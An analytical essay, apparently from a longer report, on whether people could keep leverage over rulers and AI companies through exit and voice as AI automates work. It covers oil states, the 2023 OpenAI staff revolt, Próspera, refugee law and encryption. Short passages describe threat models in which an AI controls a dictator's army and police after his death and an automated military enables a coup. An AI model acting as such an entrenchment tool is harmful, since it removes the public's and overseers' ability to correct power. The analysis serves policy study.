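In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's state revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether AI pushes other countries towards figures like Norway's and Saudi Arabia's.

Political scientists have studied whether oil money frees rulers from depending on their citizens. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviews this work and concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. It cites an analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies that found a clear negative effect of oil on democracy. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per head than Mexico successfully became democratic. The effect on authoritarian governments seems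 to have begun only in the 1970s, and studies disagree about whether oil also weakens existing democracies.

Comparing countries in this way could mislead if the oil producers would have been autocratic anyway. In the draft paper *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2007), Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries from before they came to depend on oil or minerals. For example, they compared Venezuela with Colombia, which had almost no oil, because both countries were poor and authoritarian when Venezuela found oil in 1917. Overall, they found that relying on oil or minerals had no effect on how democratic a country was.

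Haber and Menaldo had to leave Saudi Arabia and Kuwait out of these histories because both were already major producers when they became independent, so they could not use this method on some of the countries where oil and autocracy most obviously go together. But they also found no effect in worldwide data from 1961 to 2000. Ross counters that several later studies that track changes within countries did find an effect. He adds that undemocratic and violent countries attract less oil exploration, which should make oil look less harmful than it is.

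The disagreement may be partly about geography. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that any harm to democracy from oil is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin America's oil producers became democratic, and in some places oil may have helped new democracies survive. So oil money probably helps some autocrats stay in power, but a country that has it can still become or remain democratic.

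Oil-rich governments also differ greatly in how they treat their people. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, according to *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023). In Equatorial Guinea, which had about the same resource income per head, a little over $8,000 a year, they fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths.

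Eibl and Hertog think Oman's rulers were generous because they were afraid. In the 1960s and 1970s they faced a mass movement that wanted to overthrow them, and spending on health and education was a way to win over its supporters. Across oil-rich states worldwide, Eibl and Hertog found that over the 15 years after such a movement began, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than in states that had not faced one.

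Oman's government did not need its people's taxes, but it still had to worry about what they might do if they stayed, which is a form of voice. None of these studies measures emigration, so they are evidence only about how governments behave when they need little money from their citizens. The comparison with AI is also incomplete, because oil states still needed people to staff their armies and offices.

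Norway shows that elections can be a more peaceful way to restrain a ruler who no longer needs people. It had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. Many democracies also spend far more on pensioners than they collect from them in taxes. East Germany readily let its pensioners leave, but pensioners in a democracy can vote, and so can their children, who expect to need pensions themselves.

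### Soldiers and officials who might refuse

Rulers have reason to fear a revolt partly because their own forces may change sides. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government cannot do too much harm to the communities its soldiers and police come from, since those forces might overthrow it or let others do so. Individual soldiers can also refuse orders or desert.

Less dramatic disobedience also matters. North Koreans have escaped by bribing border guards, but nobody could bribe an autonomous weapon guarding the same border. Civil servants can resist by leaking a plan, resigning or working slowly. Forethought adds that governments leave many of their legal powers unused because they lack the staff. With enough cheap AI labour, a president could have every opponent's tax returns checked for errors while leaving supporters alone.

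Drago and Laine doubt that people could win concessions from an AI-powered autocracy as Omanis did. They expect surveillance to uncover most plots early and drones to defeat any armed uprising. They also warn that a ruler who has ended a revolt with concessions can return to repression once the danger has passed. Eibl and Hertog are more hopeful about how long such concessions last, because cutting a popular programme gives people a new reason to organise, but this helps only if the ruler still fears organised opposition.

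A ruler could escape this check by automating only part of his army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Partial automation would also make loyalty cheaper to buy. With $1 billion a year, a ruler could pay 100,000 soldiers $10,000 each or 2,000 drone operators $500,000 each. Losing one operator would hurt him more than losing one soldier, but few operators would want to give up such a salary, and he could watch all of them closely.

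Forethought proposes that developers train military AI to refuse illegal orders, which would replace some of the refusals humans can make now. It also wants governments to buy these systems from several companies and divide control of them among many officers, so that nobody commands enough of them to stage a coup. More tentatively, it suggests banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens.

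These rules would help only while they stayed in force. A ruler whose soldiers refuse to shoot has to persuade, threaten or replace them, and each attempt risks turning more of them against him. If an AI system refuses, he may need only a few engineers to retrain it. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but thinks they would still make a coup harder, especially if removing them also hurt other powerful people who could resist.

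### The staff revolt at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Unusually, the board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the business, and it had to put the mission of making AI benefit humanity ahead of any duty to investors. It could therefore overrule a chief executive even if doing so hurt profits.

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They demanded that the three directors who were holding out reverse Altman's firing and resign. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had already hired Altman to lead a new AI team. The letter said Microsoft had promised jobs to all of OpenAI's staff, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation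 and Altman Reinstatement*.

In the letter, the staff also alleged that the directors had said letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with OpenAI's mission (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). If the directors meant it, they were in something like the position of a ruler who does not mind losing his subjects, and the staff's threat to leave should not have moved them. But the staff would have carried on the same work at Microsoft, outside the directors' authority, so the board would have lost its influence over the technology as well as the company. Noam Brown, a researcher who signed the letter, wrote that without Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, there would be "no OpenAI left to govern".

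Altman was chief executive again by 24 November, and Hetzner (2023) described the drama that day as over or at least paused. According to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*, the employees who had threatened to resign were back at work ten days after the dismissal, under a new board that had promised an investigation.

OpenAI's staff had an unusually good exit option. They could take jobs elsewhere just by signing a contract, and California does not generally enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. If they had left, OpenAI would have kept its code but lost nearly everyone who knew how to develop it.

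It is harder to say how much the letter achieved by itself, because investors were also trying to bring Altman back and Microsoft had signalled that it would not object, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The threat was also softer than the headlines suggested, since the employees wrote only that they "may choose to resign", according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. Signing a letter alongside nearly all your colleagues is much easier than leaving your job, and nobody found out how many would have left. But the directors could not know that either, and they stood to lose almost all the company's staff if they guessed wrong.

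In this case, the staff's ability to leave helped Altman, already a powerful man, get his job back, and it defeated the board that was there to restrain him. That is true even if the board was wrong to dismiss him. The threat to leave helped whichever side the staff preferred, which here was Altman's. They could also have used it to support a board against a reckless chief executive.

### Could AI researchers do it again?

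AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. If it could do all of this work, a staff threat to quit, like the letter at OpenAI, would have little force. The outcome would then depend on who controlled the company's AI systems. If the board did, it could dismiss a chief executive without fearing a walkout. A chief executive who controlled them might be able to ignore both the staff and the board. Forethought worries more about executives, because they already run their companies day to day and could demand access to the most capable systems for themselves.

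Companies and governments still act as though they need their best researchers. American companies offer them enormous salaries and China restricts their travel, which would make little sense if AI could already replace them.

This evidence covers only the people at the top. A company might compete fiercely for a few hundred researchers while hiring hardly any junior programmers. Drago and Laine expect automation to spread through companies roughly from the bottom up, starting with a freeze on entry-level hiring. A walkout by the remaining senior staff could still do great damage, but a company would have fewer people to win over to prevent one.

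### What might keep people necessary

AI may never replace everyone. Suppose it can do 99 of the 100 tasks involved in running a power grid, and the last requires engineers on site. The grid stops if they leave, so they can demand a great deal. Drago and Laine cite a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages fall steeply as AI takes over more tasks, but later recover if there are some tasks it still can't do.

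That would be good news for most people if they could learn the remaining tasks. Otherwise, only the engineers would have much bargaining power, and that power would not protect anyone else from a ruler who knew who the engineers were.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could remain well off through investments or public payments even if work earned them almost nothing. Suppose the subject who now earns 5 from her work also receives 40 a year from shares. If the ruler takes 15 of this in tax and spends 10 on governing her, he gains 5. He would lose that 5 if she left and took the shares with her. If he could seize them when she left, he would collect all 40 and spend nothing on her.

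Capital of this kind may also be harder to hide or move than capital was in Adam Smith's day. A data centre is more like land, because its location is known and it can't be carried across a border. A government that controls the building can tax or seize it even if the owners live abroad. Most people also own too little for their investments to give them much influence over a ruler.

Companies also need customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, so any company that sells to the public has a reason to keep people happy. But most people can spend only because they earn, so they would matter less as customers as their wages fell. Companies could sell more to one another, to governments and to the rich instead. Drago and Laine think much of the economy could eventually run without ordinary consumers.

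Competition between states protects people whom more than one state wants. A researcher or investor with offers from several countries can expect decent treatment from all of them. But AI companies may gain more from this competition than people do. Suppose a government collects 75 per cent of its revenue from three AI companies and uses it to support everyone else. If one of those companies can credibly threaten to move abroad, ministers may listen to it more than to a million citizens who cost the government money.

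Drago and Laine fear that this kind of competition would make it hard to share the wealth, because a state that taxed AI to give its people an income could fall behind other states. *Position* therefore urges governments to pass a tax on AI use early, while they still have a financial reason to want their citizens to prosper.

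## What if no outside remained, and could a new one be built?

East Germans could flee to West Germany because a different government ruled there. Under a single world government, nobody could move out of its reach, and people who disliked it would have no freer country to compare it with. No such government is in sight, but fear of dangerous technologies, including AI, has led some people to argue for much stronger global authority.

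### How totalitarian states ended

Totalitarian governments try to control every part of their subjects' lives, and most have lasted only a few decades. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether this was more than luck. War destroyed some of them, including Nazi Germany after 12 years. Others softened or collapsed after a change of leader. The Soviet Union, for example, collapsed within seven years of Mikhail Gorbachev taking power.

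Caplan thinks that a totalitarian state lasts only if each leader hands power to another true believer, and that contact with freer countries makes this difficult. If the state lets its rising officials read foreign research and see how other people live, some will lose faith in the system. If it shuts them off, it falls dangerously behind its rivals (Caplan, Econlib, 2005). A totalitarian world government could escape this dilemma because it would have no rivals to keep up with.

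North Korea is an awkward case for this theory. The Kim family has ruled for more than 75 years and passed power from father to son twice, even though South Korea, next door, is much richer and freer. The country fell far behind, as Caplan would predict, but its government has survived.

Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He admitted that this involved guesswork. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also reports that he put the chance at only 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and at 25 per cent if it falls to one.

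The lower figure adds little, since a world government could hardly emerge while about two hundred countries stayed independent. The higher figure is the bold claim, because it means one world state in four would become totalitarian and stay that way for a thousand years. If the only possible outcomes were a single country or at least as many countries as now, the overall estimate of 5 per cent would imply about a one-in-five chance of a single country.

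80,000 Hours puts the chance that a ruler will use technology to entrench himself permanently at about 0.3 per cent. It assumes a 25 per cent chance that technology will make this possible, a 25 per cent chance that someone will then try, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt will succeed. The last number is low because the ruler would have to overcome fierce resistance, including from other countries, and prevent every later change that might threaten him.

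The two estimates are closer than they look, because 80,000 Hours considers roughly the next century and Caplan considers a thousand years. A risk of 0.3 per cent per century adds up to about 3 per cent over a thousand years. The estimates also measure different things, since 80,000 Hours includes cases in which a ruler permanently controls one large country and the rest of the world stays free. Both depend heavily on guesses. If a ruler who tried had a 20 per cent chance of success instead of 5 per cent, the 80,000 Hours estimate would rise to 1.25 per cent.

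Technology might solve a dictatorship's succession problem even without a world government. Caplan worried that a government could use genetic tests of personality to pick loyal successors. 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could instead leave an AI system in charge of the army and the police, with orders to pursue his goals after his death. Engineers could keep many copies of the system and correct any errors, so its goals would not change over time as Soviet officials' beliefs did. This assumes that somebody can make an AI system keep the same goals for centuries, which nobody has shown how to do.

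### Nowhere to vote with your feet

Many opponents of world government are nationalists who also want less trade and immigration, but the law professor Ilya Somin opposes a world state for the same reason he wants open borders. In an essay for the Cato Institute, he argues that people choose better when they "vote with their feet" by moving than when they vote in elections. A voter has little reason to study the candidates because one ballot almost never changes who governs, while a family that moves does get a different government and so has good reason to learn about it first.

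The subject who produced 100 could limit her ruler to taking 30 because she would keep 70 if she moved abroad. If he governed everywhere and demanded the same amount everywhere, she would lose 10 by moving and gain nothing. He could then take all 100 without building a wall to keep her in.

A democratic world government would still have to win elections. It might give many people more choice about where to live, because someone who cannot get a visa today could move freely between its provinces. Somin accepts this possibility but points out that governments often restrict movement within their own borders. He also expects a world government to take power from its provinces during crises, as central governments have done in the United States, Canada and Australia. Still, for a poor person whom no rich country will admit, free movement between provinces could help her more than the theoretical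 right to leave for another state, though it would not let her escape a bad central government.

Somin's greatest fear is that a democratic world state would eventually become a dictatorship. If the chance of this were 1 per cent each year, a figure he uses only as an illustration, it would reach 63 per cent over a century. Somin gives the total as 37 per cent, which is actually the chance that democracy would survive. The correction strengthens his argument, but he puts the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two of a world government's founding at far less than half.

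### The danger of leaving anywhere unwatched

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a danger that might require more global control. He compares inventions to balls that people draw from an urn and cannot put back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of him, Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

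Building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and large factories, which few besides governments can obtain. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home. Almost everyone would have refrained, but the few who did not could have destroyed many cities.

If a global system monitored 99.9 per cent of the world's 8 billion people, 8 million would remain unmonitored. If one in a million of those wanted to use such a weapon, eight people could do so unnoticed. The number would probably be higher, because anyone planning an attack would have a strong reason to move to the unmonitored area. A few people in a modern refuge might threaten the whole world, whereas the hill peoples of Southeast Asia could at worst raid the nearest valley.

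According to 80,000 Hours, Bostrom asks only what would follow if such a technology existed, and the common reading that he advocates global surveillance is mistaken. A comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that very good vaccines or protective equipment could defeat an engineered disease without mass surveillance. Where such defences are possible, people can keep their refuges, but a dangerous technology may arrive before anyone has built a defence against it.

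AI makes this conflict harder to resolve because it could help both the lone attacker and the permanent dictator. If governments agreed to limit the most dangerous AI development, any country that stayed out could attract developers who wanted to avoid the limit. An authority able to enforce the limit everywhere might also be able to rule everywhere. Caplan warned on Econlib (2008) that turning to world government to prevent global catastrophes could lead to totalitarianism, which he thinks is the greater threat.

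Suppose AI without global controls carried a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a world government would cut this to 2 per cent but had a 25 per cent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. The world government would be the worse choice unless the tyranny was less than about a third as bad as the catastrophe. Now suppose a narrow agreement between separate governments would cut the risk of catastrophe to 5 per cent, with a 1 per cent chance of tyranny. The agreement would be much better than either of the other options. The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on whether a narrow agreement could work.

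### Worldwide rules under many governments

Somin thinks agreements between a few major powers can handle most global problems. The United States, the European Union, India, Japan and China produce most of the world's greenhouse gases, so they could cut emissions greatly even if nobody else joined. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries reduced the pollution that was destroying the ozone layer, and members of the World Trade Organization have lowered trade barriers without giving up much sovereignty.

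Agreements to control dangerous technologies need fuller participation than climate agreements do. A small country that ignores a climate agreement adds little to total emissions, but one laboratory could start a pandemic. An agreement that covered 95 per cent of the laboratories able to make a deadly virus might therefore fail completely, even though the same coverage of emissions would be a great success.

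A rule that applies everywhere can still be narrow. Training the most capable AI models takes large data centres full of specialised chips. Inspectors could check these buildings without knowing where people live or whom they write to, so hidden villages and private messages could remain. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear sites in most countries without governing the people who live near them. But inspections do not stop a government willing to bear the consequences. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

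This approach works only while dangerous models need a lot of hardware. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that took 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years, and inspectors would have to search ordinary offices. Watching data centres also does little about a model whose weights are already public.

*The Time of Perils* (2025) argues that humanity will probably come under a "world system of governance" if it survives, and that this would greatly reduce the risk of extinction. The term covers any global institutions that can settle disputes, build trust and ease the rivalry between great powers. Such a system could still leave people many governments to choose from. But Somin warns that strong international bodies can grow into a world state in all but name, and that voters are less likely to notice the danger. Governments that cooperate closely on AI might also find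 it easier to return each other's critics, as Thailand did when it deported the Uyghurs.

### Próspera

Other people have tried to create new places to go. A charter city is a new city with its own rules, on land that a host country sets aside for it. The economist Paul Romer promoted the idea, and Honduras changed its constitution in 2011 to allow them.

Opponents filed more than 50 legal challenges, and the Supreme Court struck the plan down in October 2012, according to Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a critical history of the project. That December, Congress removed four judges who had opposed the plan. In January 2013 it passed a similar constitutional amendment, and later that year it passed a law creating Zones for Employment and Economic Development, or ZEDEs. These zones could run their own administration, courts, security and taxes, according to LatinNews' *Honduras' top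 court strikes down Zedes* (2024).

The best-known zone, Próspera, opened on the Caribbean island of Roatán almost seven years later. Tercera Información names Peter Thiel and Sam Altman as leading figures behind the venture capital funds that support it. In March 2021 the company that runs Próspera signed an agreement with the government that promised legal stability and protection for investors.

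The promise lasted thirteen months. In April 2022, after a left-wing party had won power, Honduras repealed the ZEDE law and published a decree meant to remove the zones from the constitution, as ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025) records. On 20 September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled both the law and the constitutional amendment behind it unconstitutional. According to Deloitte's *Legal Alert*, the ruling applies retroactively, as if the zones had never had a valid legal basis. A court spokesman said the judges would still have to explain what should happen to the existing zones, according to Stabroek News' *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional* (2024).

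Próspera ZEDE replied that a retroactive ruling is void, that five justices had dissented, and that a trade treaty guarantees its legal framework for 50 years. Astral Codex Ten's *Model City Monday 2/3/25* (2025), which is sympathetic to charter cities, says that conservatives had packed the court that approved the zones and that the left later filled the court that rejected them. *A Crypto Libertarian Paradise Just Lost An Existential Battle With Honduras* reports that a politician from the party that created the zones called them "legal, but not constitutional". Próspera's right to have its own rules depended on who controlled the Honduran Congress and courts.

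Próspera's strongest protection comes from outside Honduras. In December 2022 its investors filed a claim at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states. They accuse Honduras of expropriation and of breaking other promises in its trade treaty with the United States and neighbouring countries, as Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now* explains. Honduras objected that they should have gone to its own courts first, but the tribunal rejected this in February 2025. In March 2026 the tribunal refused to hear further objections, including that Próspera had never been lawfully established, separately from the main case, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026).

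The investors originally claimed $10.7 billion (Mealey's, *ICSID Tribunal Rejects Honduras' Objection To Island City Investors' $10B Claim*, 2025) and now seek $1.6 billion (Mealey's, *Honduras' Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal*, 2026). That is still roughly $150 for every Honduran, enough to give the investors some leverage over a government whose courts have declared their zone void. A Honduran cook who works in Próspera could not bring a similar claim if the zone closed, because the treaty allows only foreign investors to do so.

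Honduras rejoined ICSID on 16 August 2026, according to Mason's *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court* (2026). The zones were still legally void in September, according to Cruz's *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (2026). But Próspera was still doing business, and in July it agreed to work on biotechnology with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026).

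The government has treated Próspera inconsistently. On 17 July the economic development minister signed an agreement with Jorge Colindres, Próspera's technical secretary, recognising the zone as a go-between with foreign investors. Pineda (2026), in *Próspera*, attacks the deal for legitimising something unconstitutional. Próspera then appointed its own "civil prosecutor". The state's attorney, Dagoberto Aspra, at first considered talks, according to *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE* (Lopez, 2026). By 21 September he had filed a criminal complaint accusing Colindres and the new prosecutor of treason and usurping public office, according to *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera* (Quintero, 2026). The next day Próspera proposed talks with the state, according to *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia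 de la PGR* (El Heraldo, 2026).

### A cabin off Phuket

Seasteads are floating homes or towns whose builders hope to live beyond any government's control. In early 2019 an American, Chad Elwartowski, and his Thai partner, Supranee Thepdet, moved into a small floating cabin off the Thai island of Phuket. They believed it lay just outside Thailand's 12-nautical-mile territorial waters. In April the Thai authorities accused them of threatening the country's independence, an offence that can carry the death penalty. The couple fled, and the navy towed the cabin to shore.

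A platform twelve miles offshore would still need the coastal state's permission, because the UN's law of the sea lets that state decide who may build artificial islands up to 200 nautical miles (about 370 kilometres) out. No state owns the sea beyond that, but a platform there does not become a country. It comes under a state's law if it flies that state's flag, and without a flag it has no government to protest when a foreign navy boards it. Its residents would also have to buy food, fuel and spare parts through some country's port, and that country could refuse to supply them.

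### Who controls the air?

A settlement on Mars would be far harder for a government to shut down. The most practical launch dates come about every 26 months, so a government on Earth might need years to send police or soldiers. But under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, and a state keeps legal authority over the spacecraft it registers and the people aboard. Early settlers would also depend on Earth for spare parts, so a government could put pressure on them by stopping the next supply ship.

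The astrobiologist Charles Cockell, in *An Essay on Extraterrestrial Liberty* (2008), was more worried about power inside the settlement. A runaway in the Burmese hills had air to breathe, but settlers on the Moon or Mars would need machines to make theirs, so whoever controlled the air would control the settlers. Even a strike would be dangerous, because workers who shut down the oxygen plant would soon suffocate along with everybody else.

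A settler who wanted to leave would need a pressurised vehicle, another settlement willing to take her in and somebody to open the airlock. If one company controlled all three, it could demand almost anything from her. Cockell has since suggested designing settlements to prevent this, for example by spreading oxygen production among many independent plants. That would make it harder for one person to threaten everyone's air, but the settler would still need somewhere else to go. A group of nearby settlements that accepted one another's residents would protect her better than a single settlement, however far from Earth.

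### Exits for investors and AI companies

All these new places are expensive to build, so the people who pay for them largely decide who may enter and on what terms. Pineda complains that Honduras grants privileges to a few very rich investors while millions of people wait for hospitals, schools and drinking water. A new refuge for investors can also take land and water from people who already live there. Próspera plans to promote projects, including data centres, at Satuyé in La Ceiba, which Pineda describes as Indigenous land where nobody consulted the Garífuna people first. Indigenous leaders made a similar complaint about a technology city planned in La Mosquitia, according to Política Argentina's *Ciudad "autónoma" en Honduras* (2026).

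Defenders of the zones reply that the zones also help ordinary Hondurans. Próspera's *Potential consequences of declaring the ZEDE law unconstitutional with retroactive effect* (2024) credits the ZEDE law with more than 8,000 well-paid jobs, and Próspera ZEDE says such jobs let families earn a living without emigrating. Honduras has more than four million workers, so that is at most about one job in 500. UFM's *The Negative Impact of Prohibiting and Restricting Honduras' Special Economic Zones* argues that the court ruling will also deter foreign investment in the rest of the country. A zone could help Hondurans who can't get a visa to work abroad, since they don't need one to work in the zone.

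The broader defence is that competition between governments benefits even people who never move. Somin argues that states that must attract businesses and workers adopt better policies and cannot tax as heavily, and that other states copy the policies that succeed.

Suppose a government collects 100 from a company, spends 60 on schools and wastes 40. If a nearby zone offers to charge the company 70, the government can match the offer by cutting waste to 10, without taking anything from the schools. If the zone offers 20, the government can keep the company only by cutting the schools. Even in the first case, ministers might prefer to cut the schools rather than the waste, so families who stay need enough voice to influence what gets cut.

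The argument is weaker for safety rules than for taxes. A company that moves to avoid tax mainly costs the country it leaves, but one that moves to build a dangerous AI system could harm people everywhere, and they cannot protect themselves by choosing a stricter government.

AI companies have already threatened to leave. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, which was still under negotiation. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Such threats are hard to carry out partly because the Act applies to AI systems sold in the EU wherever their developers are based. A company that moved its laboratory to Roatán would still have to follow the rules or give up its European customers. But a rule about sales would not cover a model that a company trained abroad and kept for its own use, and it would be little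 help if a thief copied the model.

A narrow worldwide rule can limit this kind of escape without ending competition. About 140 governments have endorsed a 15 per cent minimum tax on multinational companies. Somin opposes it because it would weaken the pressure on governments to keep taxes low. In the example, a minimum charge of 60 would protect the schools and still let the zone undercut a wasteful government. A minimum of 100 would also protect the waste, and the governments that set the minimum would benefit from that.

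## Which exit options could law and policy protect?

A legal protection for exit is weak if the government or company it is meant to restrain can cancel it, so its strength depends heavily on who has to uphold it. Honduras, for example, could repeal the law that protected Próspera, but it could not cancel the investors' claim before a tribunal outside the country. Some protections also help people who leave but do little for those who stay.

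### The right to leave

Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. The Declaration is not a treaty, but Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights legally requires the more than 170 states that have joined it to respect this right. They may restrict it only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights.

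The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, reads these limits narrowly. Its *General Comment No. 27* (1999) requires that a restriction be the least intrusive one that would work and that the law behind it use precise criteria. Officials must give reasons and decide quickly. The right covers emigration as well as short trips, and it includes getting a passport. In 1982 the committee found that Uruguay had violated the Covenant by refusing, without justification, to give a passport to Sophie Vidal Martins, a citizen living in Mexico.

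Much of the human rights guidance on leaving a country applies directly to AI researchers. The UN Human Rights Committee wrote that a government may not stop someone from leaving "merely" because she holds state secrets. It also criticised governments that ask passport applicants for a supporting statement from their employer, or that stop family members from travelling together. States must also protect freedom of movement from private interference, so a government cannot easily excuse itself by leaving employers to collect researchers' passports.

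A government worried about its AI secrets could punish people who pass them on instead of stopping people from travelling. That is less intrusive but less effective, since the government may have no way to punish someone who has already left. The word "merely" seems to allow a government to stop an engineer from leaving when there is real evidence that she plans to hand over a particular secret.

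Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to leave any country, but it is weakly enforced. The UN Human Rights Committee can criticise a government that violates it but cannot force that government to let people leave. North Korea is a party to the Covenant and still shoots people at its border. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, so Article 12 does not bind it.

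Some international courts can go further and make governments pay compensation for unjustified travel bans. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Bulgaria had acted disproportionately when it took a man's passport and banned him from travelling for two years because he had broken American immigration rules. Bulgaria had to compensate him. The ban was much like China's new penalty for breaking the law abroad.

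If governments respected the right to leave, it would help nearly everyone who stayed, as long as their ruler needed them. But the ruler this right is meant to restrain also has to uphold it.

### Refuge and papers from another state

The 1951 Refugee Convention forbids governments from sending refugees back to places where their life or freedom would be threatened because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. It makes exceptions for refugees who endanger the host country's security or have committed especially serious crimes. The UN Convention against Torture forbids governments, without exception, from sending anyone, even a dangerous criminal, to a country where they would probably face torture.

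A refugee's own ruler cannot repeal the rules that protect her, because the country she reaches has to uphold them. But he can press that country to ignore them, as apparently happened when Thailand deported Uyghurs. Such pressure works less well where a refugee can go to an independent court before officials deport her.

Reliable protection abroad also helps people who never leave home. In the first section's example, the ruler could take 30 from a subject before she would leave. Suppose there were a one-in-four chance that the country she fled to would send her back, and being sent back would leave her 100 worse off. Leaving would be worth 25 less to her, so the ruler could take 55 before she left.

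Refugee rules can fail to protect the people a government most wants to keep. An AI researcher whose government values her work and will not let her leave may not count as a refugee, because she faces no persecution. Her case is stronger if she escapes and would be imprisoned for it, but ordinary punishment for breaking exit rules does not always count as persecution. Countries that want to protect her ability to leave could offer her a work visa instead, which they already have economic reasons to do.

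Someone who reaches safety may still have no valid passport. Governments solved a version of this problem a century ago, after the Soviet government had stripped many Russians abroad of their citizenship. In 1922 Fridtjof Nansen, the League of Nations' high commissioner for refugees, persuaded governments to recognise a common identity certificate, which the country where a refugee was living could issue without Soviet approval. More than fifty governments eventually recognised the "Nansen passport", and about 450,000 people received one.

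The first version did not give its holder the right to return to the country that issued it, so other countries were wary of admitting someone they might not be able to send back. The travel document that refugees can get under the 1951 Convention fixes this by letting them return while it is valid.

Governments could offer similar papers to exiles who lack refugee status but whose home state refuses to renew their passports, as Poland and Lithuania already do for some Belarusians. This would take away a ruler's power to strand his critics abroad. But such papers do little for people still at home, since the ruler's border guards can refuse to accept them.

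### Databases, encryption and spyware

A police officer who can search tax, health and travel records together can find a person far more easily than one who has to ask three offices. Some countries keep such records apart by design. Austria gives each resident a different number in each area of government. Software calculates these numbers from a secret base number with a method that is hard to reverse, so an official who knows someone's tax number cannot work out her health number. He has to go through a separate authority to match the two.

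This protects everyone, including people who have no plans to leave, because it makes it harder for a ruler to tell who could leave. But a government can change the rules. In 2018 Austria transferred the role of matching authority from its data protection regulator to a government minister. The lawful purpose of each match did not change, but the minister is less independent than the regulator.

Not collecting information is safer, because a later government cannot link records that don't exist. Before the German invasion of 1940, the Dutch population register recorded people's religion. The Dutch officials who designed it did not intend it to be used to find Jews, but the occupiers used it that way.

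The EU may soon loosen one of its limits on personal data. On 21 October 2026, the member governments agreed their position on a package of changes known as the Digital Omnibus (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the governments want to let companies train AI on personal data, even with names attached, if they have a "legitimate interest". People could still object. The European Parliament is expected to agree its position in February, and the two sides will then negotiate.

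An anonymous critic could benefit a lot from objecting to the use of her writing in AI training, since AI models are much better at identifying writers whose work they were trained on. But she would have to object before the training, and to every company that might use her writing.

The most useful legal precedent for encryption comes from a case against Russia. Its security service had ordered the messaging company Telegram to help decrypt some users' messages, which Telegram said it could not do without weakening encryption for everyone. In February 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that such a requirement violated the right to privacy. Russia, which had stopped being subject to the court in 2022, ignored the ruling. The precedent could still help people in the 46 countries that remain under the court, including Britain, whose government has sought access to Apple's encrypted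 storage.

Law can also make spyware harder to buy. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries on which military and surveillance technologies need an export licence, and it has covered intrusion software since 2013. The agreement is not binding, and each member decides which sales to approve. Israel, where NSO Group makes the Pegasus spyware, is not a member but has its own export controls.

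In 2021 the United States barred American companies from supplying the spyware maker NSO without a licence, and in 2025 an American court ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp users. The governments that buy spyware cannot repeal such measures, though they can look for another seller or develop spyware themselves. These measures probably restrain small and poor states more than China or Russia.

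### Moving to another AI provider

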